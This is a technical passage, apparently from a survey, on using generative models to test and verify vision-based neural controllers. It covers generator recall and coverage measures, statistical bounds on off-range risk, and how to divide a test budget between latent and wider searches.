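The controller is a neural network that receives images from a camera on the aircraft's wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with the aircraft at random positions and headings along 200 metres of one runway, and shrank them to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. They trained a GAN to produce such an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent numbers, which represent anything else that changes the view, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

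With the GAN attached, the combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is few enough for a verification tool to handle.

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could choose, for any state in the cell and any allowed latent numbers.
3. Use these angles and the aircraft's equations of motion to list every cell it could reach in the next step.
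4. Follow the lists from step to step. A starting cell is safe if no path from it leads off the runway.

The lists may include cells the aircraft can't reach, so the method can fail to prove that a safe cell is safe, but it can't prove that an unsafe cell is safe.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway, wherever on the runway it starts, as long as the heading error is fairly small. They also checked that the controller steers the aircraft towards the centre. If the aircraft starts on the runway with its heading off by less than 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

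The proof omits some of what the GAN learned to produce. The GAN was trained on latent numbers between −1 and 1, but Katz and colleagues allowed only those between −0.8 and 0.8 because the GAN often drew artefacts at the edge of its latent space. This restriction excludes 36% of the latent square, though they report that it hardly affected how well the generator covered the training images.

#### Measuring recall

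To measure that coverage, they looked for the closest image $G(z, s_i)$ that the generator could produce to each training image $x_i$, where $s_i$ is the aircraft's position and heading in the image. Recall at a tolerance $r$ is the share of images with a close enough match:

$$\text{recall}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\min_{z}\, \lVert G(z, s_i) - x_i \rVert \le r\Big\}.$$

They found the closest match with a verification tool, which is possible because the network is small. A poor match is therefore good evidence that the generator can't produce a closer one, whereas the inversions of Bau and colleagues might have got stuck before finding the closest match.

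Katz and colleagues compared how closely two simplified versions of their GAN matched the training images. The first, trained to imitate the original GAN's images, matched them closely. In its worst match, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle. The second, trained against the GAN's discriminator, suffered mode collapse, and its distances from the training images were clearly larger. It seemed to produce only views between two dashes of the centre line, so its closest matches lacked large parts of the dashes. Katz and colleagues used the first version for the proof.

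A collapsed generator usually makes a proof easier, because the controller has fewer images to handle. If a generator produced one perfect image for each position, the verifier would have almost nothing to check. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the generator is good, and the tester has to measure recall separately.

The distance is also hard to interpret. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from white to black, which might remove part of a dash, or that each of the 128 pixels is off by about 9% of the brightness range, which might look like slight noise.

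#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only for the generator's images, and the generator learned from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. The guarantee does not cover the rest of the runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather, other times of day and added pixel noise to future work. They measured recall on the training images, so even a perfect score would not show that the generator covers new images from the same stretch.

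### Later proofs

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, made the proof more precise by analysing the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion together, two steps at a time. The region in which the aircraft settles shrank from 661 cells to 240. They then analysed a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle, using 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. They acknowledge that safety with the GAN's images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

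Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, completed the greyscale version of this problem and most of a colour version.

| Study | Generator | Cells proven safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Greyscale GAN | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | The same GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
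| Akinwande and colleagues | Colour world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

This is a large advance in verification, but the complete proof is for a poor generator. The greyscale GAN scored 0.449 on held-out frames, on a similarity measure where identical images score 1, and Akinwande and colleagues note that it loses the structure of the scene. The colour world model scored 0.823, but they had not yet analysed most of its undecided cells.

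Their world model also makes it easier to say what a proof covers. Its latent numbers, unlike the two in the taxiing GAN, represent physical quantities such as lighting, and each has a fixed range. A proof therefore holds for a stated range of conditions, which an engineer can compare with the conditions on the road. But the world model was trained on simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

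*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* removes the latent numbers, so its model produces one image for each state. On four simulated control problems, the bounds on how safely the system behaved were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, and the images were closer to the camera's. However, the bounds are narrower partly because the proof doesn't cover variation in lighting or weather.

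Other choices make verification easier but the system worse. When Cai and colleagues had the braking controller act 5 times a second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, but the number of cells with a failure rose by 4.4%. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the part of the controller that estimates distance with a simpler network, whose average error was 0.384 metres, compared with 0.166 metres for a network of the original kind and size.

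*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) verifies a taxiing controller that acts continuously. It still uses the GAN from the original taxiing study, so the proof covers the same kind of runway images. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) both trains and verifies controllers, but it also needs small greyscale images and a small latent space.

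### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Researchers can't feasibly find exact nearest images for large generators, so they usually estimate recall from samples. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) defines precision as the probability that a generated image falls within the range of real images, and recall as the probability that a real image falls within the range of generated ones.

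They estimate precision and recall from 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. An image classifier turns each image into a list of features, which is treated as a point, so images with similar content lie close together. A sphere around each point extends to its third-nearest neighbour of the same kind, real or generated. Precision is the share of generated points inside at least one real image's sphere, and recall is the share of real points inside at least one generated image's sphere.

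When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues truncated StyleGAN completely, precision was high and recall was zero. Recall rose as they relaxed the truncation, but it was generally well below 100% even with no truncation. For BigGAN, recall was very low for lemons and broccoli, although FID, a popular score that combines quality and variety in one number, was quite good for both. A tester who used BigGAN to look for misidentified lemons would have missed much of the variety in real lemons.

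Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out a flaw in this recall. If the generator makes one bizarre image, its third-nearest neighbour is far away, so it gets a huge sphere that can contain many real images it doesn't resemble. They put the spheres around the real images instead, which include fewer oddities. Let $B_k(x_i)$ be the sphere around real image $x_i$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and let $y_1, \dots, y_M$ be the generated images. Then

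$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{y_j \in B_k(x_i)\}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{some } y_j \in B_k(x_i)\}.$$

Density replaces precision. It gives more credit to generated images in regions where real images are common, and it can exceed 1. Coverage replaces recall and is the share of real images with a generated image nearby. Delecki and colleagues used a similar measure for the lunar lander, counting how many of its known failures had a generated failure nearby.

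Even a perfect generator doesn't reach 100% coverage. If real and generated images come from the same distribution in large, equal numbers, each neighbour of a real image is equally likely to be real or generated. A real image goes uncovered if its $k$ nearest neighbours are all real, which happens with probability $1/2^k$. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k = 5$ and 10,000 images of each kind, which gives an expected coverage of about 97%.

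Later papers have found faults in these measures too. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a test in which coverage stayed at 1 as the generated samples became steadily more diverse. It also found density biased and noisy with 10,000 samples or fewer. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable as the number of samples grew. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes versions of both measures that limit the influence of unusual real images.

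The more serious weakness for a tester is that coverage can hide the loss of a small group. Suppose 10,000 real digits include five barred sevens and the generator can't draw the bar. With $k = 5$, each barred seven has only four others like it, so its sphere must extend to an ordinary digit, probably a plain seven. A generated plain seven may well fall inside, and all five barred sevens then count as covered. A group of 20 would be large enough to avoid this problem, but if the generator missed all 20, coverage would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. A tester who cares about a rare group should measure coverage for that group alone, with enough examples of it.

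### Perturbation sets

A tester may want a generator that changes a given image, for example by adding fog, instead of producing one from nothing. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train such a generator on pairs of an original image $x$ and a changed version $\tilde{x}$. The generator $g(z, x)$ takes the original and a latent vector $z$ of length at most $\epsilon$, and the perturbation set is everything it can produce from $x$. Wong and Kolter give two conditions that a good set should meet.

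- Necessary subset: the set contains a close approximation of the real change, so some allowed $z$ gives $d(g(z, x), \tilde{x}) \le \delta$ for a small $\delta$.
- Sufficient likelihood: the real change has a high enough probability when $z$ is drawn at random.

The necessary subset condition concerns what the generator can produce (its range), while sufficient likelihood concerns how probable those outputs are (its density). A generator that can produce the right fog but almost never does therefore meets only the first condition.

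Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional VAE trained well enough meets both conditions, though they note that real VAEs may not reach the theoretical limits. They also measured both. On real photographs of rooms and other scenes under different lighting, the best latent vector they found gave an average error of 0.006, and random latent vectors gave 0.049.

Both conditions apply to observed pairs, including pairs kept out of training. If all the pairs show fog, the generator can meet both conditions perfectly without being able to add snow.

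### Covering the latent space

Testers also use latent spaces to decide whether they have run enough tests. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) trains a VAE and divides each of its $\kappa$ latent numbers into $k$ sections of equal probability. A test suite has full coverage when it includes at least one test in each of the $k^\kappa$ combinations. With three sections per latent number, full coverage requires at least 6,561 tests for 8 latent numbers and about 1.9 quadrillion for 32.

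A criterion that needs fewer tests requires only that they cover every combination of any two latent numbers. With 32 latent numbers, there are 496 pairs with nine combinations each, or 4,464 in total, and each test covers 496 of them. Dola and colleagues, who also built DAIV, use this kind of combinatorial testing in Input Distribution Coverage. According to *TEASMA* (2023), the method trains a VAE whose latent numbers each ideally correspond to one feature of the input, such as the thickness of a digit's strokes. It then measures how thoroughly the tests combine these features.

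These criteria help check whether a search has explored the generator or stayed in a small part of it, but they can't reveal features that the VAE never learned. If no latent number corresponds to the bar on a seven, a test suite can reach 100% on these criteria without including a barred seven. *TEASMA* notes that the latent representation is only usable for inputs from the same distribution as the VAE's training data, so a barred seven might not count as a valid test.

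### What the reference data lack

Recall, coverage and the two conditions on perturbation sets are all averages over a collection of real examples, so a situation missing from the collection can't change the result, whether or not the generator handles it well.

Suppose the taxiing generator has a recall of 99% on dry daytime images, and 30% of real taxiing happens at night or in rain. The generator covers about 69% of real taxiing ($0.7 \times 0.99$) if it can't produce any night or rain images, and about 99% if it can produce them all. The measured recall is 99% in both cases, and the dry daytime images don't show how common night and rain are.

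Images held out of training don't help testers measure what the generator leaves out if those images come from the same daytime recordings as the training data. Testers need a sample of the situations the deployed system encounters.

### A bound on the total risk

With a sample from deployment, the tester can bound the risk that the search misses. Let $x$ be a random situation from the deployment distribution, $F$ the set of situations in which the system fails, and $R_\delta$ the set of situations within distance $\delta$ of something the generator can produce. Every failure happens either inside $R_\delta$ or outside it, so

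$$P(x \in F) = P(x \in F \cap R_\delta) + P(x \in F \setminus R_\delta) \le P(x \in F \cap R_\delta) + P(x \notin R_\delta).$$

The term $P(x \in F \setminus R_\delta)$ is the off-manifold risk, the probability that the system meets a situation outside the range and fails in it. The search gives no information about this risk. The inequality replaces it with the probability of meeting any situation outside the range, which assumes that the system fails in all of them. This assumption is pessimistic, but the tester can estimate that probability without knowing how the system behaves outside the range.

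Suppose the probability of an in-range failure is 1 in 10,000. The tester collects 3,000 independent situations from the field, and all of them lie close to the range. If the probability of leaving the range is $m$, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when $m$ is about 0.001, so the tester can be 95% confident that the system leaves the range less than about once in 1,000 uses. The bound on all failures is then about 1.1 in 1,000, and about 91% of it comes from situations the search never covered.

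| Field samples, none outside the range | Bound on leaving the range, per million uses | Bound on all failures, per million uses | Share due to leaving the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 300,000 | 10 | 110 | 9% |

With 3,000 field samples, fixing every failure the search can find would lower the bound only from 1,100 per million to 1,000. Collecting ten times as many samples would instead lower it to 200, provided none fell outside the generator's range. If three of the original 3,000 had fallen outside, the bound on leaving the range would be about 2,600 per million.

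The tester could also skip the generator and run the system on the 3,000 field samples. If it handled all of them correctly, the same calculation would bound its failure rate at about 1 in 1,000, slightly better than the bound with the generator. The generator helps bound the risk only when checking whether a sample is close to the range takes less work than checking whether the system handled it correctly. This is often true for images, because a program can look for the nearest generated image, while a correct label may need a person. A company with 300,000 unlabelled photographs might be able to check them all against the range but label only 3,000. The search also produces failures for developers to fix, which a field sample with no failures doesn't.

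### What the bound assumes

The samples have to be independent and come from deployment. If 3,000 video frames come from 30 drives and the frames within each drive are nearly identical, the tester effectively has about 30 samples, and the bound on the probability of leaving the range rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The tester must also fix the generator and the distance $\delta$ before looking at the samples. Otherwise the tester could easily widen $\delta$ until no sample falls outside the range. Conditions must also stay the same after the sampling, and an adversary who seeks out failures will change them.

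#### Weighting the failures found

The in-range part of the bound is a probability in deployment, but a search deliberately produces failures more often than deployment does. The tester can correct for this with the same kind of ratio as for the robot's move to a snowier city, now with deployment's probabilities $p(x)$ over the search's $q(x)$. This is called importance sampling:

$$P(x \in F \cap R_\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{x \in F \cap R_\delta\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

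Suppose half of 10,000 tests take place in snow, but only 1% of deployment does. The system fails 200 of the 5,000 snow tests and one of the other 5,000, so its raw failure rate is about 2%. If the tests are otherwise representative, its failure rate in deployment is $0.01 \times 4\% + 0.99 \times 0.02\%$, or about 0.06%.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combine such weighting with a search. They tested a neural network that detects runways in simulated images, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. A statistical model predicts where the network will fail, and the search picks new tests where the prediction is uncertain, along the predicted edge of a failure region, or inside the region. The method then estimates the failure probability from the statistical model instead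 of the network, so the estimate depends on how well that model has learned where the failures are. They say the method supplements the certification of machine-learning components in an autonomous cargo aircraft.

An engineer can estimate how likely each combination of two settings is in operation, but doing this for hundreds of latent numbers is much harder. The latent distribution from training can't replace these estimates, because the generator may produce foggy scenes far more or less often than they occur in operation. Latent vectors that the search could never draw need a separate bound.

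#### Behaviour near the range

The bound counts a field image as covered if a generated image is within distance $\delta$ of it, but the system may pass on the generated image and fail on the real one. This can happen even with a proof that the system passes on every generated image. Making $\delta$ smaller reduces this risk but leaves more field images uncovered.

The tester can check this by running the system on each field image and its nearest generated image, then comparing the outputs. The images need no labels if both clearly require the same response. A field sample counts as a generator failure if it is too far from the range or if the two outputs differ. If none of 3,000 samples fails either check, the bound of about 1 in 1,000 covers both problems together, and the in-range part becomes the probability that the system fails on the matching generated image. *Action-Guided Reachability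 for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* makes a similar comparison, measuring how much the controller's action changes when a generated image replaces the camera's. Training the model to reduce this difference lowered it on all four control problems, in one case from 0.248 to 0.018.

The in-range figure is usually an estimate too, with its own uncertainty. For 95% confidence in the total, the tester can use a 97.5% bound for each part. This raises the bound on the probability of leaving the range from about 1.0 to 1.2 in 1,000.

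### Estimating the probability of unseen kinds

Before collecting a new field sample, a tester can learn something about missing situations from the recordings already available. Good–Turing estimation, which ecologists use to judge how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen, needs only a count of the kinds that occur exactly once. If $n$ independent recordings contain $f_1$ such kinds, the probability that the next recording shows a new kind is approximately

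$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove one recording at random. The probability that it was the only one of its kind is $f_1/n$. We can treat the removed recording as the next one to be collected, so $f_1/n$ estimates how often a new recording will be of a kind not yet seen.

In the earlier delivery-robot example, each of 10,000 kinds of unusual situation had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per delivery, and about 90% of the kinds were missing from 100,000 recordings. About 905 kinds would appear exactly once in those recordings, so the estimate is $905/100{,}000$, or about 0.9%. The tester can calculate this estimate without having to imagine any of the missing kinds, and it matches the true probability that the next delivery involves one of them.

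Marcel Böhme, a software-testing researcher, has applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of random inputs to other software. Each distinct behaviour of the software counts as a species. If the latest inputs keep triggering behaviours seen only once, the software probably has other behaviours that the fuzzer hasn't yet triggered.

The estimate of unseen kinds depends on how kinds are defined, and finer distinctions give more unseen kinds. It also requires independent recordings, which a quality-diversity search doesn't provide because it chooses each scenario based on earlier results. Even with independent random outputs from a generator, the estimate only indicates how much more the same generator would produce. If a generator produced churches but never people, the estimate would approach zero as new kinds stopped appearing, even though people were still missing.

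When the estimate is computed from field recordings, it is more useful as a warning than as a bound. An unseen kind of situation may still lie within the generator's range, and a GAN may have dropped a kind that the recordings contain. A value of 0.9% also does not measure how often the system would fail in unseen situations. It does show that 100,000 recordings are still too few to have captured nearly everything.

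### Applying the measures to agents

Researchers have tested the proofs on agents that act over time, but only simple ones. The 2025 and 2026 studies cover braking cars, taxiing aircraft and small control problems such as balancing a pole, all in simulation. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, by contrast, evaluates its new measures on image collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

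For an agent, one field sample is a whole episode, such as a delivery or a conversation. The tester needs a measure of distance between episodes that reflects what matters to the agent, and it is unclear how to define one for conversations. If an episode counts as covered only when all of it stays close to the generator's range, long episodes will count as uncovered more often than short ones.

An agent also influences which situations it meets. A delivery robot that takes busier streets than its predecessor will meet more cyclists, so the predecessor's recordings don't represent what the new robot will encounter. The tester may therefore need new field trials for each new agent. With a classifier that reads envelopes, the tester can reuse old envelopes for each new version, because the classifier doesn't affect which post arrives.

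Such trials are practical only for modest bounds. Ten robots that each make 20 deliveries a day would complete 3,000 deliveries in 15 days. Showing with the same confidence that the robots leave the generator's range less than once in a million deliveries would take about three million deliveries without leaving it, or 41 years.

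## Searching partly outside the generator

Field trials catch only the situations that happen to arise, and rare ones may take decades to appear. A tester who suspects that the generator leaves something out can also let the search go outside the generator's range. The search can still use the generator in part, because the tester can choose how far outside the range to go and how to keep the results realistic.

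### Small deviations from the generator's output

One way to loosen the restriction is to write each scenario as

$$x = G(z) + v,$$

where $G(z)$ is the generator's output and $v$ is a list of changes to individual pixels. The search chooses both $z$ and $v$ but pays a penalty for a large $v$.

Dhar, Grover and Ermon (2018), in *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, used this form to reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the pixels, so $y = Ax$, and many images fit the same few measurements. An earlier method picked the generator output that fitted best. It needed few measurements, but if the true image lay outside the range, extra measurements soon stopped helping. Dhar and colleagues' method, Sparse-Gen, instead minimises

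$$\|v\|_1 + \lambda\,\|A(G(z)+v) - y\|_2^2.$$

The first term adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, which favours leaving most pixels untouched. The second measures how badly the image fits the measurements, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The most relevant experiment used a VAE trained on handwritten digits to reconstruct characters from Omniglot, which covers 50 alphabets. Without deviations from the VAE's output, the error hardly fell as measurements increased, and the reconstructions kept resembling digits. Sparse-Gen, which allows them, also did poorly with 100 measurements of a 784-pixel image, but with 200 it adapted noticeably better to the new characters, so the deviations had supplied content that the VAE lacked.

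Dhar and colleagues weren't looking for failures, so applying their idea to testing is an inference. A tester could replace the measurement term with the classifier's margin $s$, which falls below zero when the classifier is wrong, and minimise

$$s(G(z)+v) + \lambda\,\|v\|_1.$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the search can change any pixel freely. When $\lambda$ is very high, $v$ stays at zero and only the latent search remains. At values in between, a pixel change is worthwhile only if it lowers the margin by more than $\lambda$ per unit of change.

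However, the measurements in Sparse-Gen came from a real image and pulled $v$ towards it, whereas a failure search moves $v$ to wherever the classifier is weakest. Suppose the generator can't draw the bar on a seven, and a bar 7 pixels wide and 2 high would fool the classifier. Adding the bar changes 14 pixels, but 14 scattered dots would carry the same penalty. A 28-by-28 image has 594 places for such a bar and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ ways to choose 14 pixels. If some of those dot patterns also fool the classifier, the search will probably return dots.

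A variant of Sparse-Gen builds $v$ from larger pieces and penalises their number and size. With pieces shaped like pen strokes, a bar would incur a small penalty and scattered dots a large one. The tester would then have to know that the generator is missing strokes.

Small deviations seem more useful for checking behaviour close to the generator's range. Searching over $G(z)+v$, with $v$ no larger than the distance $\delta$ in the risk bound, tests directly for failures among images that count as covered under the bound. Xie and colleagues' condition on reconstructions defines a similar region.

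### Familiar features, new pixels

VAEs tend to smooth away fine pixel detail, so a latent search seldom tests it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues handle features and pixels separately in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022).

1. Encode the training images with a VAE and estimate how densely they fill each part of the latent space.
2. Score every available test image by this density multiplied by a measure of fragility, such as how close the classifier's output comes to its output for an image of another class. Keep the images with the highest scores.
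3. Search around each of these images, changing no pixel by more than $r$. The value of $r$ comes from the dataset, in which any two images of different classes differ by at least $2r$ in some pixel. It is 0.1 of the brightness range for handwritten digits and 0.03 for house numbers.
4. Look first for any misclassification. Once the classifier gets most of the candidates wrong, also reward a small average difference from the original image. If most candidates stop fooling the classifier, drop that reward until they do so again.

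The VAE's decoder doesn't generate these tests, so they aren't limited to images it can produce. But the search can only start from images the tester already has, and it ranks those from dense parts of the latent space first. If the test set contained five barred sevens, they would rank low because of their low density. The method therefore reaches new pixel patterns but fewer new features than a latent search does.

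Huang and colleagues compared it with random sampling from the same VAE's latent space and with Dola and colleagues' pixel search, which rewards fidelity under a VAE.

| Task | Method | Failures the VAE accepts as valid | Average distance from the starting image | Limit $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Latent sampling | 98.5% | 0.558 | 0.1 |
| | Pixel search with VAE score | 22.5% | 0.917 | 0.1 |
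| | Two-level search | 99.3% | 0.076 | 0.1 |
| House numbers | Latent sampling | 100% | 0.252 | 0.03 |
| | Pixel search with VAE score | 11.3% | 0.811 | 0.03 |
| | Two-level search | 100% | 0.029 | 0.03 |

The validity column is weak evidence because it comes from a VAE, and such validators can miss invalid images from latent-space tools. The distances are more informative. Two-level search stayed within the limit, so its images very probably kept their labels. The latent samples' distances were about six times the limit on digits and eight times on house numbers. That alone doesn't prove their labels changed, since two people's sevens can easily differ by as much in some pixel, but Huang and colleagues show a supposed 7 that looks like a 1.

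They also retrained the classifiers on the failures. After training on 5,000 failures from two-level search, the digit classifier got 96.7% of a new set of failures right, compared with 47.3% after training on latent samples. The new set contained likely images with small pixel changes, which favours two-level search because it looks for such changes. On house numbers, the same retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 94.9% to 88.7%, though retraining on latent samples lowered it further, to 82.3%.

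### Generating freely and repairing afterwards

Scenes with hard rules need a different approach, since a kitchen without a stove is useless for a cooking test however natural it looks. A tester could have the search score scenes on validity, but Nikolaidis objects that the tester may need the score for something else, such as finding failures, and that the search will still try many invalid scenes. He proposes leaving the generator unconstrained and correcting each output before the simulation.

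*Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2020) introduced this repair step for levels of The Legend of Zelda, making the fewest edits needed for a level to be playable. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues combined it with latent search in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021), which used a version of the video game Overcooked in which a robot and a human cook soup together.

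They trained a GAN on 77 kitchens based on the commercial games, plus mirror images of each. Most of the GAN's kitchens were unusable, for example because nobody could reach the stove. An optimisation program then looked for the cheapest edits that satisfied a list of rules:

- The kitchen has one human, one robot and a closed border.
- It has one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving counters, and no more than six of these in total.
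- The human can walk to all of them, to every free floor tile and to the robot.

To enforce the walking rule, the program sends imaginary units of flow out from the human's tile and requires one to arrive at each destination. Flow can enter a counter but can't leave it, so a unit arrives only if there is a clear path. Moving an object adds a penalty of 1 per tile and deleting it adds 20, which keeps the repaired kitchen close to the original.

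Repair can produce kitchens that the GAN never could, but it makes only the changes the rules require. It adds a pot if the GAN leaves one out, but it won't add a counter in the middle of the room if the GAN never draws one there, because no rule requires it. The rules can also exclude some kitchens from the search. Fontaine and colleagues capped the number of pots at two to keep the robot's planning manageable, so their program would remove a third.

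The guarantee of solvability also has an exception. The program checks paths for the human and assumes the robot can reach the same places. The researchers note that this assumption can fail if the free floor forms a single line, although the check was sufficient in practice for large kitchens.

#### Failures in the repaired kitchens

To find coordination failures, they compared the robot with one that always knew the human's current task, and searched for kitchens where the difference in performance was largest. The search therefore doesn't favor kitchens where work is slow only because everything is far apart, since that slows both robots.

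In one failure, the robot put the last onion in the pot just as the simulated human picked up another. The human walked to the full pot and waited there, blocking the robot. In another, the two got stuck in a narrow corridor, and the simulator moved them at random to free them. The robot took the human's random step backwards as a sign that the human wanted another onion, so it didn't back out of the way.

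The first failure comes mainly from a badly designed simulated human, so Fontaine and colleagues asked 27 people to work with the same robot in 12 of the generated kitchens. In kitchens where the simulation had predicted smoother teamwork, the human and robot were active at the same time more often. But the time they spent stuck didn't differ significantly between kitchens with good and poor predicted teamwork, because real people quickly gave way. Repair can make a kitchen valid, but the failure found in it may still depend on behaviour that real people don't show.

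#### A comparison with direct search

The researchers also searched without the GAN, by replacing 20 random tiles in a stored kitchen and repairing the result. These kitchens were solvable but had empty rooms and lacked the partial symmetry of human designs. This is close to the comparison a tester needs, because both searches used the same simulator and repair program. However, the researchers compared only the style of the kitchens, using two examples, and didn't count failures. Since a kitchen with empty rooms can still be solvable, the direct search might have found real weaknesses that don't show up in the GAN's tidier designs.

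### Explicit settings with a likeness score

Where a simulator has explicit settings, the search can vary those and use a generative model only to score the results. Hagg and colleagues recommended a similar division of labour after their experiment with shapes. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 tests of robot models already search simulator settings, though without a learned likeness score. With one, the search could maximise

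$$f(\theta) + \beta \log p(x_\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of settings, $x_\theta$ the resulting scenario, $f$ its failure score and $p$ the model's density. The weight $\beta$ determines how much the search cares about likeness.

This search can reach anything the settings can express. If the settings include the length of the bar on a seven, the search can produce a barred seven even though the training data had none. The likeness score and the limits on the settings keep the results realistic. The settings may still omit something important, such as cyclists in a traffic simulator.

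$\beta$ is hard to choose. A high value makes the search avoid barred sevens because they look unlike the training data, which brings back the blind spot, while with a low value the score may have little effect on the search. Dola and colleagues' pixel search gives some evidence of the second problem, since it rewarded fidelity under a VAE and yet, in Huang and colleagues' comparison, a VAE rejected more than three quarters of the failures it found. Pixels are an unusually hard case, because most combinations of pixels show nothing, while most settings of a good simulator show something recognisable.

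A tester could avoid choosing $\beta$ by making likeness one axis of a quality-diversity grid, which would keep the worst failure found at each level of likeness. Reviewers could start with the most ordinary scenarios and work towards the strange ones. A barred seven would remain in the archive. The tester would still need to check the density, since some models give high density to plain images whatever they show. None of the experiments above tests this design.

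### Dividing a test budget

Suppose a tester can run 1,000 simulations and must divide them between a latent search and a wider one. People review every reported failure. The following figures are invented, but the yields are within the range found in the human studies.

- In the latent search, 20% of runs report a failure, and 40% of these are valid.
- In the wider search, 50% of runs report a failure, and 10% of these are valid.

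A latent run therefore produces 0.08 valid failures on average, and a wider run produces 0.05. To maximize valid failures, a tester should give all 1,000 runs to the latent search, which would produce 80 on average. If the wider search's yield rose above 16%, it should get all the runs instead. Splitting the runs never produces more valid failures on average than using the better search alone, because each extra run of the same search adds the same expected number.

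But many of those 80 failures will have the same cause. Bensalem and colleagues' formula counts each failing scenario only once, so finding it again doesn't reveal any more of the risk.

Suppose the system has 20 separate faults. The latent search can reach 10 of them and the wider search can reach all 20, and each search's valid failures are spread evenly over the faults within its reach. One latent run then has a 0.8% chance of finding a particular fault inside the range, and one wider run has a 0.25% chance of finding any particular fault. After $L$ latent runs and $W$ wider runs, the expected number of faults found is

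$$10\left[1 - 0.992^{L}\,0.9975^{W}\right] + 10\left[1 - 0.9975^{W}\right].$$

| Latent runs | Wider runs | Failures to review | Valid failures | Separate faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 80 | 10.0 |
| 800 | 200 | 260 | 74 | 13.9 |
| 500 | 500 | 350 | 65 | 17.1 |
| 100 | 900 | 470 | 53 | 18.5 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 18.4 |

The split of 100 and 900 finds the most faults, even though it ranks near the bottom of the table on valid failures. The latent search is still worth a small share because it finds the faults inside the generator's range faster.

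A more even split may make better use of reviewers' time. Moving from 500 wider runs to 900 adds 120 failures to review and finds only 1.4 more faults. Leaving some simulations unused can also make sense. With 200 wider runs, stopping the latent search after 300 runs instead of 800 saves 100 reviews and finds only about 0.5 fewer faults, because by then the latent search is mostly finding the same faults again.

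If review time is no obstacle, the best number of latent runs is approximately

$$L^* = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\frac{a-b}{w\,b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the chances that one latent run and one wider run find a particular fault, and $w$ is how much a fault outside the range matters compared with one inside. The formula assumes equal numbers of faults inside and outside. With $a = 0.008$, $b = 0.0025$ and $w = 1$, it gives about 100 latent runs.

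If only 1% of the wider search's failures are valid, $b$ falls to 0.00025 and the best number of latent runs rises to about 430. The other 570 runs then find roughly one extra fault, and reviewers have about 170 more failures to check than if all the runs were latent. If 10% are still valid but faults outside the range cause a tenth as much harm in deployment, the best number of latent runs is about 390.

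In practice, the tester doesn't know how many faults lie outside the range, and there may be none. A pilot of 100 wider runs would give reviewers about 50 failures to check. In the original example, it would find at least one fault from outside the range 92% of the time. Even if all 50 failures prove invalid, the tester can't rule out the wider search, because its true yield could be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. At that yield, if half the faults lie outside the range, the formula would still assign the wider search over 800 of the 1,000 runs.
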